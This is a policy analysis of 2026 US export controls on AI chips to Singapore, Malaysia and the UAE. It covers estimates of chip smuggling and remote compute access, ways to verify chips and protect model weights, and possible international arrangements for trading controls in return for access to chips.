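An Emirati company, such as a bank, can apply to BIS to join the approved list and, if accepted, import chips without applying each time. Data centres in other countries could once seek a similar "validated end user" status, which let approved sites receive chips under a general authorisation. BIS removed that status in November, Holland & Knight notes. A Singaporean bank therefore has to obtain licences or rent computing power.

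In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects the rule to hurt telecoms companies, research institutes and government AI projects that want to own their chips more than companies that rent from American cloud providers. He also expects months of delay for new projects with Chinese links, and says some Malaysian data-centre deals had stalled even before the rule because lenders wanted to know when the chips would arrive.

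### How a government's conduct affects its companies

When BIS reviews an application, it weighs the destination's export controls and its government's cooperation. A Singaporean bank with a perfect record could therefore do worse because of its government's conduct, or better if BIS values the on-site checks that Singapore has allowed. BIS has not published a scoring system, so the governments of Singapore and Malaysia don't know how much a new law or another inspection would help their companies.

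BIS also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. Greenberg Traurig lists the possible consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country;
- new licence requirements for advanced chips;
- a downgrade of the country's export control status;
- blacklisting and temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved.

A downgrade could remove Singapore from A:6. This threat is awkward for Singapore's government, which says it does not enforce American export controls. If Singapore lets traders openly ship AI chips to China, American officials could say that it tolerates evasion. Singapore could answer that it has no duty to enforce another country's law and that it lets American officials inspect its companies.

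### Chips billed to Singapore and chips used there

Suspicion of Singapore comes partly from the gap between its share of Nvidia's sales and its use of the chips. According to HeadTopics, Nvidia reported that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of the company's global revenue from chip sales, but only 1 percent of the chips are used there. The article dates both figures to 2025, but it does not name a source for the 1 percent or make clear whether it is a share of Nvidia's worldwide sales or of the sales recorded in Singapore.

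On either reading, the gap does not measure smuggling. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the vast majority of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. A multinational's Singapore office might legally pay for servers that the manufacturer ships directly to Germany. The same arrangement could disguise a sale to China, and no one could tell the difference from the invoice alone.

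The new requirement covers chips sent to Singapore or transferred within it, so the invoice address alone would not make it apply to the German shipment. Wong expected Singapore to lose some transshipment business and thought it could manage the loss. He was more concerned about chips for local companies and data centres, and said his government tracked how they were deployed.

### How the governments replied

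Singapore's ministries said on 17 November that they were studying the rule and exploring "trusted access" for local companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Wong repeated that Singapore does not enforce other countries' controls, but offered to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore. The same day, Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for access.

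Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply but said he was unclear how the rule would affect individual companies' financing. Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. The week before the rule, he had announced that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would give Malaysia information about imported chips that its permit rule does not collect.

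Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country did not want to become a hub for sending these goods to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and consulting its industry.

Washington soon took a friendlier tone towards Singapore. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said the United States wanted it "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. He promised continued access for "trustworthy entities" but announced no change to the licence requirement. The Commerce Department decides on export licences, and praise from the State Department does not bind it.

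### Did the UAE have better controls or less diversion?

BIS calls the UAE "a regional leader" in running a trade control system, which compares it with its neighbours, not with Singapore. Little in the public record suggests that the UAE controlled AI chips better than Malaysia, which had a threshold for them and a permit procedure. BIS also kept the licence requirement for every private company it had not approved, so it was not relying on the UAE's controls. It put Malaysia and Singapore under the same requirement, although Malaysia had written a chip rule and Singapore relied on investigations.

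BIS may have better information than the public. Its officer in the UAE could know how often Emirati inspectors open containers, and a confidential assessment might have favoured the UAE. Outsiders cannot test this from what has been published so far.

The amount of diversion explains the choice of the four Asian countries fairly well. According to Hendrichs, most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the previous two years had passed through Southeast Asia. But the number of reported cases also depends on where investigators look. Singapore's bad publicity came partly from its own police, and a government that never investigated would have fewer known cases.

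The comparison with the UAE is also difficult because the three countries faced different American rules. The United States had required licences for AI chip exports to the UAE since 2023, partly because it feared that the chips would go on to China. Most buyers in Singapore and Malaysia needed no licence, so smugglers would prefer to use those countries. If less diversion took place in the UAE, the licence requirement may be the reason. No public estimate compares the amounts diverted through the three countries.

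### Did alliances or investment decide the matter?

The UAE's close defence partnership with the United States explains its move into A:5 better than a general preference for allies does. Such a preference would not explain why the five-country list includes Thailand, a US treaty ally. Like the UAE, India was already a Major Defense Partner when BIS moved it into A:5 in 2018. But the UAE's move came almost two years after it received that title, so its help in Operation Epic Fury may have mattered more than the title.

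The UAE's military support explains the chip approvals less well, because BIS kept the licence requirement for most Emirati companies after moving the country into A:5. G42 and eight American technology companies got free access to chips, but the UAE's defence contractors did not. This fits the AI and investment agreement of May 2025, which BIS cited as the basis for the approvals. However, the UAE supplied both military support and money, so this one case cannot show whether either would have been enough alone.

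A preference for American operators explains more of the details. The Bangkok Post reports that in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data centre operator". The approved list in the UAE and the exemption in the five countries both favour American companies, and G42 and Core42 have to become American to keep their approval without applying again. This pattern fits a security motive, because American companies are easier for BIS to supervise, and a commercial one, because they profit from the rule. The preference does not explain why the UAE's government agencies need no licence, for which the defence partnership is a better explanation.

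### Was the November rule a bargaining tool?

The November rule took effect on the day President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told CNA that it could give the United States a "fresh bargaining chip". However, concern about relations with China may have delayed the rule for months before officials saw any use for it in negotiations. News' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Lutnick of resisting tougher restrictions, and that Trump defended Lutnick as trying to avoid damage to relations with China. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted the rule.

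The Megaspeed scandal probably helps explain the timing. It cannot have started the policy, because the draft for Malaysia and Thailand was more than a year old. But according to press reports, that draft did not include Singapore, where Megaspeed has its headquarters. Fedasiuk believes the scandal made several departments more willing to restrict China's access to American technology.

Singapore and Malaysia lost licence-free access to chips while the United States was licensing large sales to China itself. It approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data released by a House committee. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that, on the day of the announcement, Trump called selling chips below the most advanced level "a good thing". This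 combination of policies makes more sense if American officials mainly wanted to decide which chips Chinese companies could use, and on what terms, than if they wanted to keep every advanced chip from China.

Tariff bargaining explains little about the choice of countries. Malaysia had signed an agreement to align with American export controls but had not yet brought it into force. Singapore was not in that position but received the same licence requirement.

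BIS's next decisions could help distinguish between these explanations. If it renews the approvals of G42 and Core42 in April 2027 even though they have not become American companies, investment and defence will look more important than American ownership. If Singaporean companies regularly obtain licences faster than comparable Malaysian ones, the quality of a government's controls or its cooperation with BIS may be starting to matter. Researchers would need figures on approvals, refusals and waiting times for each country to check this.

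## What must a non-member be able to do for mirrored controls to work?

Mirrored controls, which a non-member copies from a regime or another state, can fail at any stage from a buyer's first order to a court's verdict. Officials may fail to recognise the chip, identify the buyer's owner, or discover that the chips have been moved after delivery. A non-member can copy a threshold in a few lines of legal text, but it needs engineers, customs officers, company records and inspectors to prevent these failures.

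### How much computing power gets around the controls?

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling. By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought an estimated 660,000 H100s' worth of computing power into China, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch combined two estimates. The first starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain. Epoch reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then divided it by the share of smuggling it thought anyone had detected. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, a detection rate of 25 percent implies 400,000 in total, and a rate of 10 percent implies a million. Epoch's median estimate of the detection rate was 25 percent,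 with a range of 10 to 80 percent.

The second estimate starts from the grey market inside China. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000) and added an allowance for smuggling that bypassed these sellers. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

The cases of the server maker Super Micro and the cloud company Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversion in Epoch's list. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Earlier estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk fall in a similar range, but ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

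Estimates of rented computing power are even less certain. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised by Business Standard. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the figures as 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 (22 percent) and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027 (32 percent), so "a quarter" slightly overstates the 2026 share.

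ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share of China's computing power at about a fifth in November 2026, and at a third for the computing power that can train its most advanced models. In April, using an earlier model, ChinaTalk put the overall share at more than a third. American rules allowed most of this renting until November 2026, so the estimates mainly show how much a control on shipments leaves out.

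### Recognising the chip and judging the order

Officials must first be able to tell that a shipment contains controlled chips, which is difficult when the paperwork says only "servers" or "laboratory equipment". C4ADS (2026), an American group that studies illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of contracts worth many millions, so an officer who read only the contract's title would have missed them. Such failures show up when controlled chips appear in a foreign buyer's records but not on any export permit. To prevent them, customs needs the model and number of the chips, and someone who can calculate their performance.

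A licensing officer then has to judge whether the order makes sense. According to the American indictment in the Super Micro case, which Epoch quotes, the front company that ordered the servers could not have stored or used that many. One simple check is to compare the order with the buyer's electricity supply. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 2,000 of them need up to 1.4 megawatts before cooling. If the buyer's building has a 200-kilowatt connection, the chips are probably going somewhere else. An office that approves nearly every application may not be making such checks.

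Officials also have to decide on licence applications in reasonable time. ChinaTalk reports that American licence processing times have risen sharply in recent years, and that BIS expects its November 2026 rule to add about a hundred applications a year. A single application can be enormous. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned all the applications without a decision. The number of licensing staff is therefore of little use without knowing the size and difficulty of their cases.

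### Finding the real owner

A Chinese company can buy chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, and the subsidiary can buy them through another company. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that its licence requirement is based on the parent company's headquarters, wherever the subsidiary is, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* warns exporters not to rely only on the recipient's location.

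A non-member that copies this test needs records that identify a buyer's ultimate parent. Suppose a fund in the Cayman Islands owns a Singaporean cloud company, and a group in Shenzhen owns the fund. If Singapore's officials can see only the fund's name, the cloud company passes the test. Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute told CNA that data centres are especially hard to trace because their owners include private equity firms, pension funds and large cloud providers. One warning sign is a company with no history that suddenly places orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

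### Following the chips

Chips imported honestly can later be sold abroad illegally. Wihardja says Thailand has not fully implemented its export control framework and Indonesia has no dedicated one, so goods imported there may be "loosely re-exported elsewhere without clear legal consequences". Unrecorded re-exports leave a gap between the number of chips imported and the number accounted for. If a country imports 100,000 chips, records the re-export of 20,000 and can find 70,000 in its data centres, 10,000 are unaccounted for.

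The same comparison can be made for a single company. According to reporting that Epoch cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, might have been in storage, and Epoch allowed that none may have reached China.

Officials have to check how chips are used after delivery, and one visit may not be enough. A broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch lists the order's 2,400 chips as diverted. Nvidia's staff wanted to see that the equipment was properly installed. Government inspectors would also need to return without notice and compare serial numbers.

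Checks become much harder once chips are in China. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* argues that nobody can feasibly control who uses them there or for what. A non-member can check chips on its own territory more easily than the United States can, because it can send inspectors to the data centres.

### Detecting rented computing power

When a data centre rents out chips, nothing crosses the border for customs to inspect, so the evidence is in the operator's records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that cloud providers already record which type of chip each customer uses and for how many hours, because they need this for billing. A government with legal power over the service could require operators to keep these records and show them to inspectors.

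A customer can stay below a threshold by renting from several providers, because each provider's records would show only its own share of the customer's use. To catch this, a government needs to combine the providers' records and match customers by their real owners.

A non-member may also need to know what the customer runs, since the American rule exempts recommender systems. DayOne, which operates the two largest of the Johor sites that ChinaTalk discusses, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance according to ChinaTalk. If an operator could call all of such a customer's work "recommendation", the control would have little effect.

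Software can help a little. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power consumption and network traffic. But researchers measured that accuracy in cooperative data centres, and have not systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work. The classifiers also distinguished AI training from other computing, which is easier than distinguishing a recommender from a chatbot. An inspector would probably need some access to the customer's software.

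Electricity use far above what a site's declared customers should need is a sign that the controls are failing. Officials cannot identify the customer or the task from a power meter, but they can use its readings to decide which sites to visit first.

### Investigating and punishing

A country may have no smuggling cases because it has no smugglers or because no one is investigating, so a lack of cases proves little. Cases also take a long time. In the Super Micro case, Epoch notes a long gap between BIS's hold on shipments to the front company and the public indictment. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that existing laws make it difficult to collect detailed data on smuggling. Investigators in a trading hub also need records from the manufacturer's country, and C4ADS found that buyers exploit poor coordination between jurisdictions.

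Penalties have to outweigh the profit from illegal sales. In one case on Epoch's list, a seller allegedly received $103 million for chips with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million. If the profit was $53 million and the chance of being caught was 25 percent, a fine would have to be more than $212 million for the expected loss to exceed the profit. Prison sentences and the loss of suppliers would also deter sellers. Where penalties are too low, the same people return under new company names. China does not prohibit the resale of these chips, so courts in other countries have to deter sellers.

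### What can verification add?

Export controls depend on someone being able to verify where chips go and who uses them, but Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to do this. Registries, inspections and location checks could help.

A registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and site. Inspectors could then check a random sample instead of every chip. If 100 of a site's 2,000 chips are missing and inspectors look for 60 randomly chosen serial numbers, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Serial numbers also prevent an operator from showing the same chips at two sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that governments could start physical inspections immediately, with security cameras to confirm that the chips stay in place.

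A location check could reduce the need for visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply 4 milliseconds after sending its message, the chip is within 400 kilometres. It could be in Johor, just across the border, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can slow the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. But a smuggler who extracted the key could have a computer in Johor answer for a chip in Shenzhen, so Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering.

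| Method | What it shows | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' shipment reports | Which company received the chips | Required by US rules for US-owned recipients in five countries |
| Checks on data-centre customers | Who owns the company that rents the chips | Sellers must obtain them under US rules |
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips are at the site | In use at selected sites |
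| Hidden trackers | Where a shipment goes | Reportedly in some US shipments |
| National chip registry | Which chips should be at each site | Malaysia has announced a partial step |
| Tamper-resistant location checks | Roughly where each chip is | Proposal |
| Computing meters on chips | How much work each chip has done | Needs further research |

The Tech Portal reported on the trackers, and The Vanguard USA reported Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose chip imports and power use. The United States' January 2026 licensing policy in the Federal Register (2026) also requires Chinese recipients of licensed chips to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

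The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. Computing meters would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years until enough chips have them. A non-member that wants results before 2030 should therefore start with a registry and inspectors.

### Model weights

None of these checks would reveal a stolen model. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts files finds nothing missing. Customs can't find the copy either if the thief sends it over the internet.

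The main protection has to be at the developer and at any data centre that holds the weights. Few employees should have access, the system should log every transfer, and someone who did not make the transfer should review the log. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and then monitoring the site closely.

A limit on outgoing traffic would also help, because a large model's weights are far bigger than the answers sent to customers. Copying Kimi K3's weights would take 26 days at 10 megabits per second, compared with 37 minutes at 10 gigabits, so the operator would have much more time to notice. The slower connection could still carry a couple of hundred ordinary text answers a second. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

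A government that controls weights can require these measures, inspect the logs and make companies report thefts. Without such duties, it might learn of a theft only when the model appeared online. A similar foreign model would not prove theft, because its developer could have trained it on the original's answers, a method called distillation. Chip controls also offer some protection because, as ChinaTalk points out, running a stolen model for many customers takes a lot of computing power. But ChinaTalk expects that Chinese developers who lose access to rented chips may try harder to steal weights.

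### What the controls cost the country that adopts them

Besides delaying chip deliveries and data-centre financing, licensing can cause a country to lose its role as a computing hub. Matthias Hendrichs, the adviser to AI companies, told CNA that Malaysia could be especially exposed because it has built the most capacity, partly to meet Chinese demand. He thinks companies in the region will still get AI through American cloud providers, but that the region will be less likely to host the computers.

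Host countries have already begun to lose customers. After American officials raised concerns, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, according to ChinaTalk. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report that Asia now has spare computing capacity. Traders may also send shipments through ports with fewer checks, and the hub they avoid would lose income even from legal cargo.

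Another drawback is dependence on decisions made abroad. On 29 September 2025 BIS brought in the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. Six weeks later it suspended the rule. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the agency extended it. A country that had copied the rule in October would have had to choose within weeks between suspending it too and being stricter than the United States.

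Washington had suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a deal with China. In return, China suspended the worldwide controls on rare earths that it had announced in October 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). China also promised general licences for rare earths and several other materials to American users and their suppliers. A non-member that copied American controls could anger China without being included in such a deal.

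Companies that obey foreign controls can face legal trouble in China. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 prohibits organisations and individuals from applying, or helping to apply, foreign governments' discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens and organisations. Those harmed can sue in Chinese courts. Separate Commerce Ministry rules from the same year let the ministry forbid Chinese companies from complying with particular foreign laws.

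A Malaysian cloud company with an office in Shanghai might therefore be sued if it cancelled a Chinese customer's contract. It could argue that it was following Malaysian law, but the Chinese law covers restrictions by any foreign state. A control that names China is easier to attack as discriminatory than one that applies the same threshold to every destination, as the EU's does.

### Are the costs worth it?

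A trading state could reasonably conclude that mirrored controls are not worth adopting. It would pay for inspectors and lose customers, while most of the security benefit would go to the United States, which itself licenses large chip sales to China. Those customers might still get computing power elsewhere. An analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* expects middlemen may be able to lease it in Japan or Kazakhstan.

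Chinese companies might also rent computing power in the United States. ChinaTalk notes that the November rule does not cover data centres there, although it expects BIS to clarify this. A revised Remote Access Security Act would close that gap by treating remote access as an export, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The House has passed the bill, but industry groups and foreign governments have resisted it. Until the gap closes, a data centre in Johor that turns away a Chinese company may lose the contract to one in Virginia.

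Malaysia and Singapore, however, bear many of these costs whether or not they copy American controls, because American law already restricts their chip imports. Their own enforcement adds costs, but it also gives them information about what companies do on their territory and a better argument when BIS reviews licence applications.

Enforcement at a few sites could also have a large effect. ChinaTalk finds that three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Untracked sites could lower that share, but a few Malaysian inspectors could check a large part of the known capacity. Replacing it elsewhere would take time, since a new site needs a building, a power supply and chips. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percent of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay the country's most advanced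 computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. In Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations says that losing all access to overseas computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

The reply is stronger for Malaysia than for a country with two small data centres, which would pay for a licensing office and stop very little. The reply also doesn't show that Malaysia would gain from delaying Chinese AI. The best argument for enforcement is that Malaysia needs chips and could get them more easily if it enforced the controls, but BIS has not promised easier access. A cautious government could begin with measures it would find useful anyway, such as prosecuting false customs declarations and keeping a chip registry that helps it plan electricity supply.

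### A test of equivalent practice

The test in License Exception IEC involves comparing only technical parameters, so an official can apply it from documents alone. An outside assessor could start by comparing two countries' control lists in the same way, then test how officials apply them.

| Ability | What the assessor does | Evidence of equivalent practice |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Gives officials ten chip data sheets, some just above and some just below the threshold | They reach the same answers as the other country's officials |
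| License | Reads 50 recent decisions chosen at random | Officials checked the buyer's site and power supply, and decided on time |
| Identify the owner | Picks buyers whose parent companies the assessor already knows | Officials can name the parents from their own records |
| Control transit and re-export | Compares manufacturers' shipment records with customs records | The numbers match, or officials can explain the gap |
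| Check use after delivery | Picks 60 serial numbers at random | Inspectors find each chip or a record of its lawful transfer |
| Detect rented computing power | Asks who the largest customers at each big site are | The answer fits the operator's bills and the site's power use |
| Investigate and punish | Follows every case from the past three years | Officials pursued credible tips, and penalties exceeded profits |
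| Protect weights, if controlled | Makes an authorised test transfer without warning the staff who review the logs | The staff notice and report it |

No country is likely to pass every part of this test. The largest case on Epoch's list involved an American manufacturer subject to American law, and the alleged scheme still moved servers worth up to $2.5 billion. An assessor should therefore apply the same test to the United States and judge other countries against its results, including the failures.

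## Could members and non-members agree on a standing exchange?

A standing exchange would specify in advance which controls a non-member must adopt and which chips it would receive in return. No existing agreement does this for AI chips. License Exception IEC has a similar structure, because it rewards a country for each matching control, but it does not cover AI chips.

Governments could build something broader in at least four ways. They could extend the Wassenaar Arrangement, form a smaller group outside it, sign a chip treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), or rely on political deals such as Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. The first two rows of the table are sketches that draw on existing regimes and licence exceptions. The third follows a published proposal, and the fourth describes deals that governments have already made.

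| Design | Entry test | Benefit | Who decides | How a state loses the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar with AI entries and adherents | A formal promise to follow the lists | Briefings, and easier licences if individual suppliers grant them | All 42 members, by consensus | The members agree to remove it, or a supplier changes its own rules |
| Smaller group of willing states | Equivalent AI chip controls, in law and in practice | Licence-free trade in agreed chips | The group, under a voting rule set in advance | It fails a review and does not fix the problem in time |
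| Chip treaty | Safeguards on AI development, and chip tracking | Permission to import the most advanced chips in large numbers | The participating states, with help from a new agency | They find that it no longer complies |
| Pax Silica and bilateral deals | Negotiation, mainly with the United States | Whatever the deal contains | Mainly the United States | Mainly at American discretion |

### Extending Wassenaar

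A Wassenaar entry for AI chips would help non-members even if the Arrangement never recognised adherents, because any government could copy the entry and point out that 42 states had agreed on it. Recognising adherents without adding the entry would do little for AI, because they would be promising to follow a list that doesn't rate chips by AI performance.

Both changes need consensus, so a single member could block either. The deadlock over new entries would probably stop the first. The second, recognising adherents, might be easier because it restricts no exports and Wassenaar could copy the Australia Group's simple notification procedure.

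However, an adherent could not count on receiving chips, because access would depend on a supplier's own rules, for example on whether BIS moved adherents into a better Country Group. It would also be hard to remove an adherent that stopped enforcing its controls, because removal would require consensus and one friendly member could block it. American officials would therefore have good reason to keep their own licence requirement.

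### A smaller group

Some Wassenaar members have organised outside the Arrangement before. The White House's *Joint Statement on the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2021) committed several governments to spend a year working on "a voluntary, nonbinding written code of conduct" covering software and other technologies that enable serious human rights abuses. Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom expressed support. Governments can start an initiative like this without Russia's consent, but a nonbinding code gives a trading hub little reason to turn away customers.

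A group for AI chips could start from IEC instead. If BIS extended the exception to its chip entry, 3A090, and published what each country's controls lacked, Singapore could see that it needed a performance threshold, adopt one, and receive chips without individual licences. BIS would also have to test enforcement, for example with the equivalent-practice test described in the previous section.

The group would also have to settle the difference between the American and EU thresholds. It could limit licence-free trade to chips that both lists cover, so that a chip delivered to Europe would need a European licence to leave.

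A standing exchange would not work without the United States. Japan and the Netherlands could offer a hub easier access to their chipmaking machines, but they could not promise it Nvidia chips, which need an American licence wherever they are made.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would export the most advanced chips in large quantities only to countries that supervise AI development. An International AI Agency, which does not exist yet, would help write the safeguards and check compliance. The safeguards could require developers to notify their government of large training runs, protect model weights and let independent experts test their models. The idea comes from Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars parties from exporting nuclear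 material to states that do not comply with international safeguards.

The entry test would cover how companies use chips inside a country as well as what they export. Malaysia could have flawless export controls and still fail the test if nobody supervised training runs in its data centres.

A few governments could start the agreement, because the main chip suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield argues that withholding chips would be effective because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive, so countries cannot stockpile them. The restriction would cover less than 1 percent of high-end chips and would not affect ordinary electronics. A country that lost access could regain it by complying again.

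Several of the proposal's assumptions look weaker in late 2026. Belfield described smuggling as relatively small, but Epoch AI later estimated that it was a major source of China's computing power. Belfield also described American controls as cutting China off from advanced chips. The United States has since licensed large sales to China, and a country that can buy chips without joining has less reason to join.

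The UAE is another difficulty. Belfield expected that it and Saudi Arabia might resent losing chips for lacking effective regulation of advanced AI. The July 2026 approvals did not require such regulation, so the UAE would now have to accept a stricter deal than the one it has.

Belfield acknowledges that critics could call the agreement unfair, as they do the NPT, because it would divide states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. The reply is that existing chip controls already divide them, and the agreement would at least give outsiders a way in. This reply works only if suppliers apply the test equally. Nuclear suppliers did not, since they gave India a waiver but gave none to Pakistan or Israel.

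The agreement would also take a long time to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted its model inspection agreement about thirteen years after its founding. Belfield therefore proposes starting with a registry of the most advanced chips, then adding records of each change of owner and random audits. Governments could take those steps before agreeing on an agency.

### Pax Silica

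Pax Silica is the only one of the four designs that already brings many members and non-members together. The US State Department launched it in December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who created it, said at a June 2026 summit that new members would bring it to 22 signatories, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Startmag's *All about Pax Silica* gave the total as 24. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the EU was among the new signatories. Taiwan has endorsed the principles in a separate statement but has not signed.

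The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not require signatories to adopt any export control. Its closest passage recognises the importance of "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. A copy in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* uses stronger wording, referring to "coordinating" enforcement and to "countries or entities of concern". It is unclear why the texts differ, but even the stronger wording concerns policies that signatories already have. The declaration also does not guarantee access to technology, since signatories will only "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners".

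Ten participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. Four of them (Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) belong to no export control regime. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines sensitive technologies as goods, software, knowledge and other inputs whose theft or illicit transfer would cause certain harms, such as giving hostile actors a meaningful military advantage. Chips and model weights could fit this definition, but it contains no threshold that a customs officer could apply. The signatories plan working groups, including one on security and resilience, which could write a more precise test.

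The Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* argues that the real test will be whether partners' access to chips and other hardware changes. Singapore's access got worse. The US Commerce Department announced the new licence requirement the day after Singapore signed. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that the UAE joined Pax Silica at the beginning of the year. The UAE got better terms in July, but BIS gave other grounds for them.

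Pax Silica signatories get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). The article describes membership as based on what each country can contribute, such as minerals, energy or money, and reports that at least three members have committed sovereign wealth funds. A country with good export controls but nothing else to offer might therefore have little chance of an invitation.

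CEPA's *Pax Silica* argues that the coalition needs to define clearly who qualifies and what partners are responsible for. It also quotes the technology policy researcher Pablo Chavez, who uses the phrase "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington" to describe the American decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a 25 percent fee while asking partners to coordinate their controls.

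Bilateral deals can impose firmer obligations. Malaysia's unratified trade agreement with the United States would require Malaysia to align with all American export controls in force, but even this agreement does not guarantee it any chips.

### When does adoption pay?

An example with illustrative figures shows why the missing promise matters. Suppose that adopting strict chip controls would cost a hub $300 million a year in earnings from transit trade and another $50 million in enforcement. Suppose also that assured access to chips would be worth $700 million a year more to the hub than its current access. The table compares adoption with doing nothing, in millions of dollars.

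| | Supplier keeps its promise | Supplier withdraws access |
|---|---|---|
| Value of assured access | +700 | 0 |
| Lost transit revenue | −300 | −300 |
| Enforcement | −50 | −50 |
| **Result** | **+350** | **−350** |

If p is the probability that the supplier withdraws access after the hub has adopted the controls, the hub's expected gain is:

**Expected gain = 700 × (1 − p) − 350**

Adoption breaks even when p is 0.5, so it does not pay if the hub thinks withdrawal is more likely than not. The break-even probability is much lower if the hub can already get most of its chips through individual licences. If assured access added only $400 million, the break-even probability would be 12.5 percent. If assured access added less than $350 million, adoption would not pay even with a perfectly reliable supplier.

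The terms of withdrawal matter as much as its probability. Suppose the supplier had to give notice and deliver chips already on order, so that the hub kept half of the $700 million even after a withdrawal. The hub would then break even in the worst case and gain in all others.

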